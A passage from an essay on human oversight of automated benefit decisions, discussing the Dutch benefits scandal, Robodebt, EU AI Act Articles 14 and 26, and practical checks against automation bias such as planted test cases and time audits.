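There were good reasons to pay quickly and leniently. The benefits office's records had already proved unreliable in the Hawaï case, and asking families for documents again would have repeated part of the injury. A wrong refusal could also leave a family in debt for more years, while a wrong payment costs the treasury money. Some parents who did receive a letter may still have lost a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so failing this test does not mean the office treated them well.

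This argument supports skipping a full reassessment, but it gives much less support for ignoring a register that staff could presumably have searched in minutes. They could have used it to choose files to check more closely, without refusing anyone solely because of an entry. According to NRC's sources, nobody examined the register before assuming that it was incomplete. Officials who approved these claims without consulting it were rubber-stamping in the parents' favour, and their superiors had again received warnings.

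### What the European AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These duties will apply to most high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, from 2 December 2027.

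Neither article mentions caseload. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. The Act's definition of AI may matter more, because it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging but covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from past applications. The Australian health department insists that its aged-care tool is a set of rules and not AI. If a European agency used such a tool and could sustain that claim, Article 14 would not require the agency to let assessors disagree with the tool.

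### Checks an agency could run

An agency can test whether its officials can catch mistakes by planting errors in their queue, which does not require a new law. Experiments such as those of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc support this as a way of measuring attention, but they do not show that it makes officials more careful. A planted case could also reveal that officials lack a power they need. If Services Australia's staff had received a test file in which cancelling the payment was plainly unfair, they would have discovered at once that the system gave them no way to continue it.

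The agency can also make accepting an output as much work as rejecting it. Britain's IPIC tool requires an explanation only for rejection, and the Australian referral route adds work only for an assessor who disagrees. Busy people will probably avoid the extra step, but the size of the effect is unknown. An agency could measure it by giving half its teams a form that takes equal effort for either choice, then having independent reviewers redo a sample of decisions from both groups.

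Time audits have somewhat better support. Studies have linked time pressure to overreliance on decision support, and the British visa inspections showed that a daily benchmark can be converted into minutes per decision. Neither establishes how many minutes are enough. To estimate that, an agency could ask experienced officials to examine 50 ordinary cases properly and record how long they took. If the average were 90 minutes, a target of 12 cases a day would require 18 hours of work. The agency could include the average time per case among the documented assumptions in its next budget proposal, so that Finance would have to see it.

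Targets could also give officers credit for errors they correct, though the research on accountability supports this only indirectly. The credit would have to be large, especially if errors were rare. In the earlier invented example, a proper check took as much extra time as five quick approvals, and a third of the figures were wrong. An officer would need three checks to find one error on average, so each correction would have to count for 15 approvals to make up for the extra time. If only 2 per cent of the figures were wrong, it would have to count for 250. A reward that large would tempt officers to "correct" sound decisions. The agency would do better to give credit for each proper check, whatever the result, and have someone else re-examine a sample of the corrections.
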